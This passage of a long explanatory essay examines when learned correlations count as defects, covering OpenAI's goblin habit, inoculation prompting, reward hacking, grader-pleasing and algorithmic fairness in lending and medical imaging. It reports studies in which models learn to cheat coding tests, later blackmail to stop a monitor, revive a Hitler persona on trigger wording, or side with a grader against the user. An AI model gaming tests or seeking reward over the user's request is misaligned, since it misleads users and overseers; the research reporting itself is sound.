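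The reward applied only to Nerdy, but during training mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own answers as training examples helped the habit spread. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

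It isn't obvious which standard makes the goblins a defect. A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer less accurate, and people use such metaphors too. The reward was for playful language, and a goblin metaphor is arguably playful. The problem was how often the creatures turned up. OpenAI even says that a single "little goblin" could be charming, so there may be no individual answer that anyone could call wrong.

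The best argument from intent is that OpenAI designed the style for people who had selected Nerdy, but other people got it as well. For those who did select Nerdy, there is little to judge by except their reaction, and OpenAI says that people find the goblins either delightful or annoying. It published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction against goblins. OpenAI also had to use judgement in the clean-up, classing "raccoon" and "pigeon" as verbal tics but most uses of "frog" as legitimate.

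### When permission changes what a model learns

Designers can also change their instructions to control what a model learns. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, but still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure in training to change the model's general behaviour.

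The method can also work on a classic spurious correlation. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and all the others had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance did badly. Training on the same reviews and ratings, with an added instruction that described the training pattern, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

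This method requires designers to know about the unwanted pattern in advance, and small changes in wording can matter. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues told a model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

The method matters more for reward hacking, because a model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model during training that hacking was acceptable prevented much of this misalignment.

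In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then measured its misbehaviour elsewhere, such as whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models trained with the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also learned to hack, but they scored close to models that never had. Another team found no measurable benefit from such permission, so the effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

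Permission therefore seems to change two things about the same act, such as making a program exit before any test can run. The act no longer breaks the model's instructions, and learning it does less damage to the model's behavior in other situations. Later experiments don't fit well with one possible explanation, that the model learns from whether it is breaking a rule as well as from the reward.

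If a model's view of the rules were what mattered, teaching it beforehand that hacking is acceptable should also work. Jose and Stastny trained a copy of their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had learned without permission. (Some of its misbehaviour had appeared before it learned to hack.)

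The suppressed behaviour can also return. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that could make GPT-4.1 identify as Hitler. Without inoculation, the model did so in 31% of answers to a question about its name. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction after training, seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates. A different training instruction worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

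Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that instructions negating the original permission often still triggered misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction tends to bring back more of the behaviour when it produces internal activity similar to what the training instruction produces.

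Developers can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the exact training instruction, the model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions about 22% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and about 12% if it had learned from its own. Similar or opposite instructions produced no misaligned replies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that adding the instruction to only part of the training data reduced the unwanted trait in all 36 comparisons, and clearly reduced it in 33.

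A model that responded to the meaning of a permission would not react this way to its opposite, so at least some of the effect must come from the wording, which acts as a cue. If developers permitted a hack but never said so, that would change whether the hack counts as a defect but not what the model learned. They could also change what it learned by stating a permission they don't mean, without any change in what they want.

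Inoculation prompting generally involves insincere permission, since developers permit hacking during training so that the model won't do it later. A hack in training complies with the written instruction, but the developers don't want the model to do the same for users. Whether the hack counts as a defect depends on whether one takes their intent to be the written instruction or the behavior they want for users.

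### Pleasing the grader

A model can also do what its designers want for a reason they would reject. The o3 models whose honesty depended on what they had learned about their grader were part of a wider study. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also tested harmless choices, such as two equivalent styles of code, A and B. As in the honesty test, they compared two copies of a model that had learned opposite preferences, this time for the grader and the user, and measured

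grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

A large positive gap means the model sides with its grader over its user. In other tests, the researchers replaced the user with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. The grader's advantage tended to grow over o3's training, while the average gap between the other parties stayed small. As a check, they tested a model that others had trained to hack rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

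In another example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4, which fit the grader's rule but not the user's request.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking. A model can hack by habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering its grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it predicts that good behaviour will earn the reward. If the grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeking model's answers will match those of one that follows the designers, much as "go right" looked like "get the coin". Designers who intended only good answers would then have no complaint, but those who also wanted the model to be honest when nobody was grading it would object.

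The o3 versions in this study had no safety training, so the results don't show how strongly released models seek reward.

### Intentions that change, and bad ones

Designers often don't know what they want until they see what a model does. OpenAI formed its view of its models' goblin references only after they had become more common, and a designer might not think about colour and shape until an agent heads for a yellow gem. This is a sensible way to improve a product. But if designers' latest reaction always decides what counts as a defect, they can never be wrong about it, and nobody has a standard to train the model to meet before they react.

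Designers' reactions to a learned correlation carry more weight if they show what the designers would have said before training, if asked. OpenAI would probably have agreed beforehand that people who hadn't selected Nerdy shouldn't get Nerdy's habits. It is much less clear what the maze designers would have said about a yellow gem, so calling the agent's choice a defect afterwards looks more like making a new decision than discovering an earlier intention.

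Even a clear, settled intention may be a bad one. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that whoever writes the highest-ranking rules could direct the whole system towards any objective. OpenAI defends its ranking by arguing that if a company trained models to disobey instructions it considered bad for society, it would be making moral judgements for everyone. That is a reason for models to follow instructions, but it doesn't show that the instructions are good.

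Suppose a lender wants a model to use applicants' postcodes because they indicate race, and the model learns to do so. The lender's specification is clear and the model meets it, so the model has no defect if designer intent is the standard. The applicants it turns down could still object, even if its predictions were accurate.

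## When is an accurate predictor unfair to use?

Those applicants would have a complaint even if the correlation held in every region. Most such complaints concern a *protected attribute* or a feature that stands in for one. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or policy restricts as a basis for decisions.

### A filter that penalised the word "gay"

Websites use toxicity filters to find abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a filter trained on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion-page comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

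The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing "gay" was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. The network could have learned to tell insults from harmless uses by the surrounding words, but harmless examples were so rare that doing so would have reduced its training error very little.

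The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used "gay" and similar terms harmlessly, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the average for comments of the same length. They then tested the filter on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all …" and "I am a … person, ask me anything", completed with many different identity terms. A measure of how much the false-alarm rate varied between terms fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random passages instead gave 77.7.

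The repair barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments, where the AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.959. For the same reason, the problem had not shown up in the AUC on those comments before the repair.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from unfairness, which depends on what a website does with the scores. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner and other people will have to wait. If the moderators publish each batch all at once, the bias may not be unfair to anyone.

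### Why deleting the attribute fails

Removing an unfair feature doesn't reliably make a model fair, as Amazon found with an experimental tool for rating job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned the tool, whose models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to these terms, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

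A feature that stands in for a protected attribute is a *proxy* for it. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two racial groups, A and B, apply for loans. Earlier discrimination has left group B with smaller savings, so only 70% of its applicants would repay, compared with 90% of group A's. Within each group, people would repay at the same rate wherever they live.

| Postcode | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B | Would repay |
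|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 88% |
| South | 100 | 900 | 72% |

The lender approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repayment. A model that uses only race approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If the lender deletes race and the model uses postcodes instead, it approves everyone in the North and nobody in the South. 90% of group A and 10% of group B then get loans, so the gap in approval rates falls only from 100 percentage points to 80. The postcode predicts repayment accurately, but only because it indicates race.

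Deleting postcode as well as race from a model's inputs may not help much if they still include where applicants shop, which school they attended and their first names. Each clue may be weak, but together they can identify a person's race quite well. Similarly, toxicity filters have flagged harmless greetings in African American English, and engineers can't remove a dialect from text by deleting a list of words.

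### Proxies and resolving variables

Since a model can reconstruct almost any attribute from other features, some researchers ask how a protected attribute came to influence the decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then follow the paths from the protected attribute to the model's prediction.

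They call a variable on such a path *resolving* if the attribute influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". In the loan example, savings might be a resolving variable. Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B have savings. Suppose also that in both groups, 95% of people with savings repay and 45% of people without savings do. These figures give the same overall repayment rates as before. A lender who knows each applicant's savings gains nothing from also knowing their race or postcode. Lending to everyone with savings means approving 90% of group A and 50% of group B.

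Whether the remaining gap is fair depends on whether one accepts savings as a reason for it. If so, one can say that the lender treats people with the same savings alike. But someone who thinks a lender should not pass on the effects of earlier discrimination would not count savings as a resolving variable. On that view, the model shows *unresolved discrimination*, meaning that at least one path leads from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

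Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's view, because it treats every path as suspect until somebody justifies it. On what they call the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a feature that somebody has labelled a proxy. A prediction R is then free of *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy P to a different value would make no difference to how the predictions are distributed:

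P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)), for all values p and p′

Meeting this condition sometimes requires using the proxy. Suppose high borrowing costs in the South lower the credit rating of everyone who lives there by 30 points, and let S be 1 for people in the South and 0 for everyone else:

rating = own record − 30 × S

A lender who deletes the postcode but keeps the rating still penalises people for living in the South. Now suppose the lender gives the postcode a weight w:

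score = rating + w × S = own record + (w − 30) × S

The postcode has no overall effect when w is 30, so the model needs the postcode as an input to add the 30 points back. Kilbertus and colleagues show that leaving the proxy out is enough when the proxy doesn't affect any of the model's other inputs.

They also proved that investigators can't in general tell from data on attributes, features, predictions and outcomes whether a model shows unresolved discrimination, even after people have agreed which variables are resolving. Two different sets of causes can produce exactly the same data, with discrimination in only one of them. Investigators therefore need some knowledge of the causes as well as a view about which influences are acceptable.

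### Which paths are fair?

A famous case from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how much depends on that view. In 1973, the university's six largest graduate departments admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women. The figures for each department look very different:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
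| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Women applied mostly to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Sex could therefore affect admission directly, if an admissions committee treated men and women differently, or indirectly, through the choice of department.

*Path-specific fairness* allows an attribute to influence a decision along some causal paths but not others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines it with a thought experiment in which the attribute changes along the forbidden paths and keeps its real value along the others. Decisions are fair if this change would not alter the average decision for applicants who are alike in the respects the analyst has chosen.

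One can do this for women as a whole with the Berkeley figures. Changing sex along the direct path only means keeping each woman in the department she chose but admitting women at that department's rate for men. The six departments would then have admitted about 555 women instead of 557. Changing sex along the other path only means distributing the women across departments as the men were, but keeping each department's admission rate for women. The departments would then have admitted 51.6% of the women instead of 30.4%.

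So these figures show almost no discrimination against women overall if only the direct path is unfair, but a great deal if the path through department is unfair too. Researchers usually treat only the direct path as unfair. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes an analysis that labels the direct path unfair and the path through department fair, and *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) also says that one can judge the choice of department not to be unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) uses the case to motivate a method in which the analyst forbids some paths and allows others.

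That may be a reasonable judgement about an admissions committee, which didn't choose where women applied. But if teachers had steered girls away from mathematics, or the university had given fewer places to the subjects that women preferred, somebody asking whether the whole university was fair to women might judge the path through department unfair, even though the admissions figures would be the same.

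*Counterfactual fairness* in its original form forbids every path instead of choosing between them. It requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different, much as Veitch and colleagues required a review's predicted sentiment to stay the same when the cuisine changed. But forbidding every path is also a moral judgement, and a strict one, because it rules out even the effect of department choice.

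The calculations above also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. For example, if the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, similar admission rates could conceal discrimination against them. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that most work on causal fairness mentions the Berkeley case, but none had given a definitive verdict that allows for unrecorded factors.

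Once someone has chosen the forbidden paths, a method can remove their influence. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) describes a test on the records of the same 4,526 applicants, altered so that the decisions directly favoured men. A model that used both sex and department predicted these altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy, while one that used only the department path reached 67.9%. Removing the direct path with the paper's method gave 67.1%, close to the 67.9% it was meant to match. The lost accuracy is no reason to keep using sex here, because the more accurate model was better only at predicting discriminatory decisions.

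### What people think is fair

If labelling a path requires a moral judgement, the public could make it. For the 2018 paper *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 people whether it was fair for software that predicts reoffending to use various facts about a criminal defendant.

The researchers also asked about eight properties of each fact. Three resemble the grounds for calling a correlation a defect: whether the fact is relevant, whether people can assess it reliably and whether it causes crime. The other five are moral or social: whether the fact is private, whether the defendant chose it, whether it results from belonging to a protected group, whether using it could create a vicious cycle and whether using it could widen disparities. A person's answers about these properties predicted with more than 85% accuracy whether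 that person would call the fact fair to use.

People often disagreed about which facts were fair to use. The same properties predicted most people's judgments of fairness, so much of this disagreement may be about whether a fact has those properties, such as whether a defendant's friends influence the chance of reoffending. Evidence could settle some of these disputes, but it is less likely to settle whether a fact is too private to use.

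*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača and others, 2022) later found that people's views on bail decisions varied with their politics and their own experience of the bail system. A survey's result can therefore depend on who takes part, and a majority could approve of a feature that is unfair to a minority.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators and courts have already made some of these judgements. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets out the details in Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders may generally consider any information they obtain, as long as they don't use it to discriminate on a prohibited ground.

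Lending rules don't allow or forbid features solely according to how well they predict repayment. A lender may use age in a credit score if the scoring system is statistically sound, but may not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than younger ones. It may not use race or sex in the score, however well they predict repayment. It also may not use statistics about which groups are likely to have children and lose income as a result. It must judge the reliability of part-time income from the applicant's own circumstances, not from averages for part-time workers.

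For most other features, statistical evidence is enough. Lenders must check their scoring systems often enough to be sure the systems still predict risk, but they don't have to explain why each factor works. The CFPB's official interpretations (2014) require a lender to tell rejected applicants the actual reason, such as the age of their car, even if the applicants may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

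European law is stricter about using sex to price insurance. An EU directive of 2004 required equal prices for men and women but let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court held that an exception with no time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. It did not find that the statistics were wrong.

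The ruling left insurers free to use many features that correlate with sex. In guidelines on the judgment, the European Commission said insurers could still charge more for cars with larger engines, even if men tend to drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, the Commission accepted engine size as a resolving variable.

American law also addresses proxies through *disparate-impact* liability, which makes some practices unlawful because of their effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance.

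In a disparate impact case, a claimant first shows that a company's practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The company can defend the practice by showing that it is a business necessity, but it can still lose if another practice would meet the same need with less disparity.

In the loan example, the postcode rule approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and 88% of its borrowers repay. The savings rule approves 90% of group A and 50% of group B, and 95% of its borrowers repay. If the postcode rule were challenged in court, the lender could show that postcodes predict repayment but would probably still lose, because the savings rule is better for both the lender and group B. The savings rule might well survive a challenge. Regulation B used to give a similar example, in which a minimum income might exclude women and minority applicants more often, but the lender could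 defend it by demonstrating a relationship between income and creditworthiness. NCRC (2020), a coalition of community organisations, quoted this example when it asked for a stricter standard.

### The change in 2026

The US government has now withdrawn this approach from its credit rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation to state that the Act does not allow such claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the change took effect on 21 July, and the regulator had not taken this position before in nearly 50 years.

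The CFPB argues that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in employment and housing cases. It also fears that lenders who worry about unequal results will start to consider race when designing their policies, or avoid useful innovations. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Opponents pointed to the Act's history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. Many added that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex AI systems.

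Under the regulator's new wording for credit, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of" helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. A lender who wants a model to use postcodes because they indicate race would still break the rule, but a lender whose model learned the same pattern from repayment records without anyone intending it would not.

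On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued to overturn the CFPB's changes. Rouzer (2026) reports this in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second such case. The changes don't alter the Supreme Court's decisions on employment and housing, so a mortgage lender could still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act over a model that would be lawful under Regulation B.

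### Must a factor make sense?

Many people who learn that a lender turned them down because of the age of their car will want to know why it matters. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call a model *nonintuitive* if people can follow its rules but can't see why they work. They distinguish this from a problem easily confused with it, that a model is *inscrutable* because its rules are too numerous and complicated for anyone to follow. As an example of a rule that is simple to state but mystifying, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast.

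A lender could avoid the second problem by using only factors that make intuitive sense. Selbst and Barocas think this would give up too much, because machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody had imagined. Intuition can identify obviously good and bad rules, but these patterns just look strange. They argue that insisting on causes instead of correlations wouldn't help, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. They suggest judging such models partly by how people built them, which requires developers to document the options they considered, the choices they made and the constraints they worked under.

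There is still reason to be more wary of strange factors where discrimination is possible. If nobody knows why breakfast fruit predicts repayment, nobody can tell whether it does so by indicating ethnicity, or judge whether the connection is fair. Even good documentation of how the developers found the pattern may not explain why it holds.

A lender can partly check for this by testing whether the factor still predicts repayment within each group. Postcodes in the loan example would fail, because members of group A are equally likely to repay in the North and the South. But the check requires data on race, which Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking for, except for purposes such as testing their own compliance. It also can't settle every case. Savings would pass because they predict repayment in both groups, but people could still object that using them carries the effects of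 past discrimination into new decisions.

### When leaving information out does harm

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that hiding information from a model, the usual remedy, can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who treats equal scores alike will therefore detain some women who are less likely to reoffend than some men the judge releases. Taking sex into account would correct this.

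The Test-Achats ruling had a similar drawback. On average, young women make fewer and cheaper car insurance claims than young men, but European insurers can no longer charge them less for that reason.

Hiding information can also hurt everybody. If the lender in the loan example knew nothing about its 2,000 applicants, it would estimate that each had an 80% chance of repaying. It would lend to all of them at its present threshold, but to none if it raised the threshold to 81%. More information about individuals helped the half of group B who were very likely to repay. The lender that knew about savings could identify them, whereas the one that relied on postcodes rejected most of them.

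This argument seems to persuade members of the public. Julian Nyarko, Goel and Roseanna Sommers found in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2021) that people generally opposed using race or gender to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Support rose substantially after people read a short passage explaining that leaving these facts out could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants.

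One reply is that the figures may not measure reoffending accurately, because courts usually learn of a new offence only if the police make an arrest. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have more recorded offences for the same behaviour. Adding race or postcode could then improve a model's predictions of arrests while making its estimates of crime less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem. It affects their example too, but it would explain the difference between men and women only if women who reoffend are less likely to be caught.

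A careful young man who pays more for car insurance because other young men drive badly has a complaint, even if the price is accurate on average for young men. Insurers can partly address this by recording how each customer drives, just as a lender could look at each applicant's savings. Better individual data can make the protected attribute less useful for prediction, although collecting it costs money and may intrude on privacy.

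*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* also raises a mathematical objection to the causal definitions. It proves that they almost always lead to policies for which there is an available alternative that everyone in a broad class of people would prefer. In university admissions, this class includes anyone who values both well-prepared students and a diverse student body, however they weigh the two. Under one prominent definition, a university would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

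This is a serious objection for anyone who judges an admissions policy by which students it admits. But some people think a university wrongs an applicant by letting race affect the decision along a forbidden path, even if the resulting class is better prepared and more diverse. The theorem gives them little reason to change their minds, because it doesn't account for that wrong.

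## What happens when the tests disagree, and who decides?

One person may judge an admissions policy by the students it admits, while another objects to how race influenced the decision. They are applying different tests to the same policy. Machine-learning researchers also apply different tests, often without saying which. In their survey, Bell and Wang count how often researchers use each one.

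### What researchers object to

Bell and Wang searched a database for papers that used the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut". They kept the 713 that had at least one citation and a free copy online. They found 49 relevant papers in a random sample of 200 of these, and added 16 that other papers often cited. Each of them read the 65 papers separately and noted why the writers thought a correlation was bad, and then they agreed on a list of reasons. They and a research assistant applied this list to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant.

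| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share of all 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper could raise several objections. The textbook definition of "spurious" came last.

The survey covers published arguments, which may differ from those researchers make in the laboratory. Its search terms would also miss papers that discuss the same problem under another name, such as "dataset bias". Bell and Wang settled the classification by discussion, so another team might get somewhat different counts. The counts also don't show whether a common objection is a good one.

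Bell and Wang find that much of the list depends on designer intent, which isn't itself listed. Papers that call a feature irrelevant rarely define relevance, and usually mean relevance to the task as the researcher pictures it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder".

The evidence suggests that whether a correlation is a defect depends on what somebody wants the model to do. Relying on the same fragile texture can be harmless in a museum's network and a security flaw in a website's. But a verdict can still be wrong for a given purpose. For example, a hospital that wants to know which of its patients have pneumonia would be mistaken to rely on its own mark, because all its X-rays carry it, whether or not the patient is ill.

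People can also criticise the purpose. The lender who wants to use postcodes because they indicate race has a model that serves this aim perfectly, but applicants still have good reasons to object. Such disputes are harder to settle than a question about the length of a ladder, but having a clear aim doesn't make the lender right. Bell and Wang probably accept that a choice of standard can be wrong, since they write that choosing one standard over another carries scientific and moral accountability.

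### Six cases and five tests

The table applies the five tests to cases from earlier sections. "Pass" means the test gives no reason to call the correlation a defect. "Depends" means the answer changes with how people use the model, and a dash means the test hardly applies.

| Learned correlation | Causal | Human-like | Stable | Intended | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital token on a chest X-ray | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
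| Non-robust pattern in a photograph | Unknown | Fail | Depends | Depends | – |
| Knee X-ray feature that predicts pain | Unknown | Fail | Unknown | Pass | Pass |
| Identity words in a toxicity filter | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Depends |
| Goblins in metaphors | Pass | Pass | Depends | Depends | – |
| Exploited test suite | Depends | Depends | Depends | Fail | – |

The token fails almost everything, which may be why so many writers use it as their example. The other cases are less clear.

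People can't see the non-robust pattern, but a designer who wanted only accuracy and expected no attackers would be glad of it.

Radiologists don't use the knee feature, but the study was designed to find something their grades miss, and using the feature could help patients with unexplained pain.

The toxicity filter's correlation between the word "gay" and abuse passes the stability test because abusive commenters target gay people, and Bell and Wang expect this to continue. It fails the other tests because the word itself doesn't make a comment abusive, and a careful moderator would read the rest of the sentence. Whether the correlation is unfair depends on what the website does with the scores.

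A goblin does make an answer more playful, but whether anybody wanted one depends on whether the user had chosen the Nerdy personality.

For the exploited test suite, the answer depends on whether the outcome is a high score or a working program. Editing the tests reliably causes a high score, and a programmer who cared only about the score might do it too, but it does not help produce a working program.

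Counting passes and fails wouldn't settle any of these cases, because how much each test matters depends on what the model is used for. A website that deletes comments has good reason to care more about fairness than stability, while a team that only wants to forecast next month's abuse has good reason to care more about stability.

### Networks that can tell a patient's race

A harder conflict arises in medical imaging. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays in three large American collections. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. Radiologists had generally assumed that race was almost impossible to identify from X-rays. *Demographic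 bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a later comparison on 480 chest X-rays, in which a model's features revealed more about patients' demographics than three experienced radiologists could tell.

Gichoya and colleagues couldn't find out what the networks were using to identify patients' race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave only 0.65. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough. Removing information about race from the images may therefore be impossible.

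Other kinds of scan may differ. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasounds and did not carry over well to other institutions.

A network's features can be used to predict a patient's race even if the network doesn't use race to diagnose disease. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) took a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.80, but they got 0.77 to 0.79 from a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a disease network relies on race.

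A disease network does have something to gain from race, because recorded rates of disease differ. In the collection from Boston, 27% of scans from White patients and 16% of scans from Black patients carried the label for fluid around the lungs. Suppose an X-ray shows signs that are four times as likely in patients with the fluid as in patients without it. Then

odds of fluid after seeing the X-ray = odds before × 4

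These signs raise the chance of fluid from 27% to 60% for a White patient and from 16% to 43% for a Black patient. A network that ignored race would start from the overall rate of 25% and give both patients a 57% chance.

If the hospital follows up every patient who scores above 50%, a network that uses race will miss Black patients who have the fluid and these signs, while catching White patients just like them. A network that ignores race will catch both groups, but its scores will be too high for Black patients on average, so more of them will have unnecessary follow-up.

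The tests disagree here. Using race makes the scores more accurate in Boston, but the difference between groups isn't stable. In the Stanford collection, the rates were 41% and 33%. No radiologist would read race from the image, and race may be linked to the disease only indirectly, for example through income. The recorded rates may also be wrong. Glocker and colleagues warn that doctors may have systematically misdiagnosed some groups. If so, a network that learned the lower rate for Black patients would repeat the doctors' mistakes.

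### Fair in Boston, less fair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested what happens when engineers try to remove such shortcuts. They gathered about 854,000 chest X-rays from six collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston collection alone, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They measured the *fairness gap*, which is how much more often a network missed ill patients in one group than in another.

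With standard training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Networks whose features contained more information about a patient's group also tended to have larger gaps. For race and lung fluid, the correlation between the two was 0.71.

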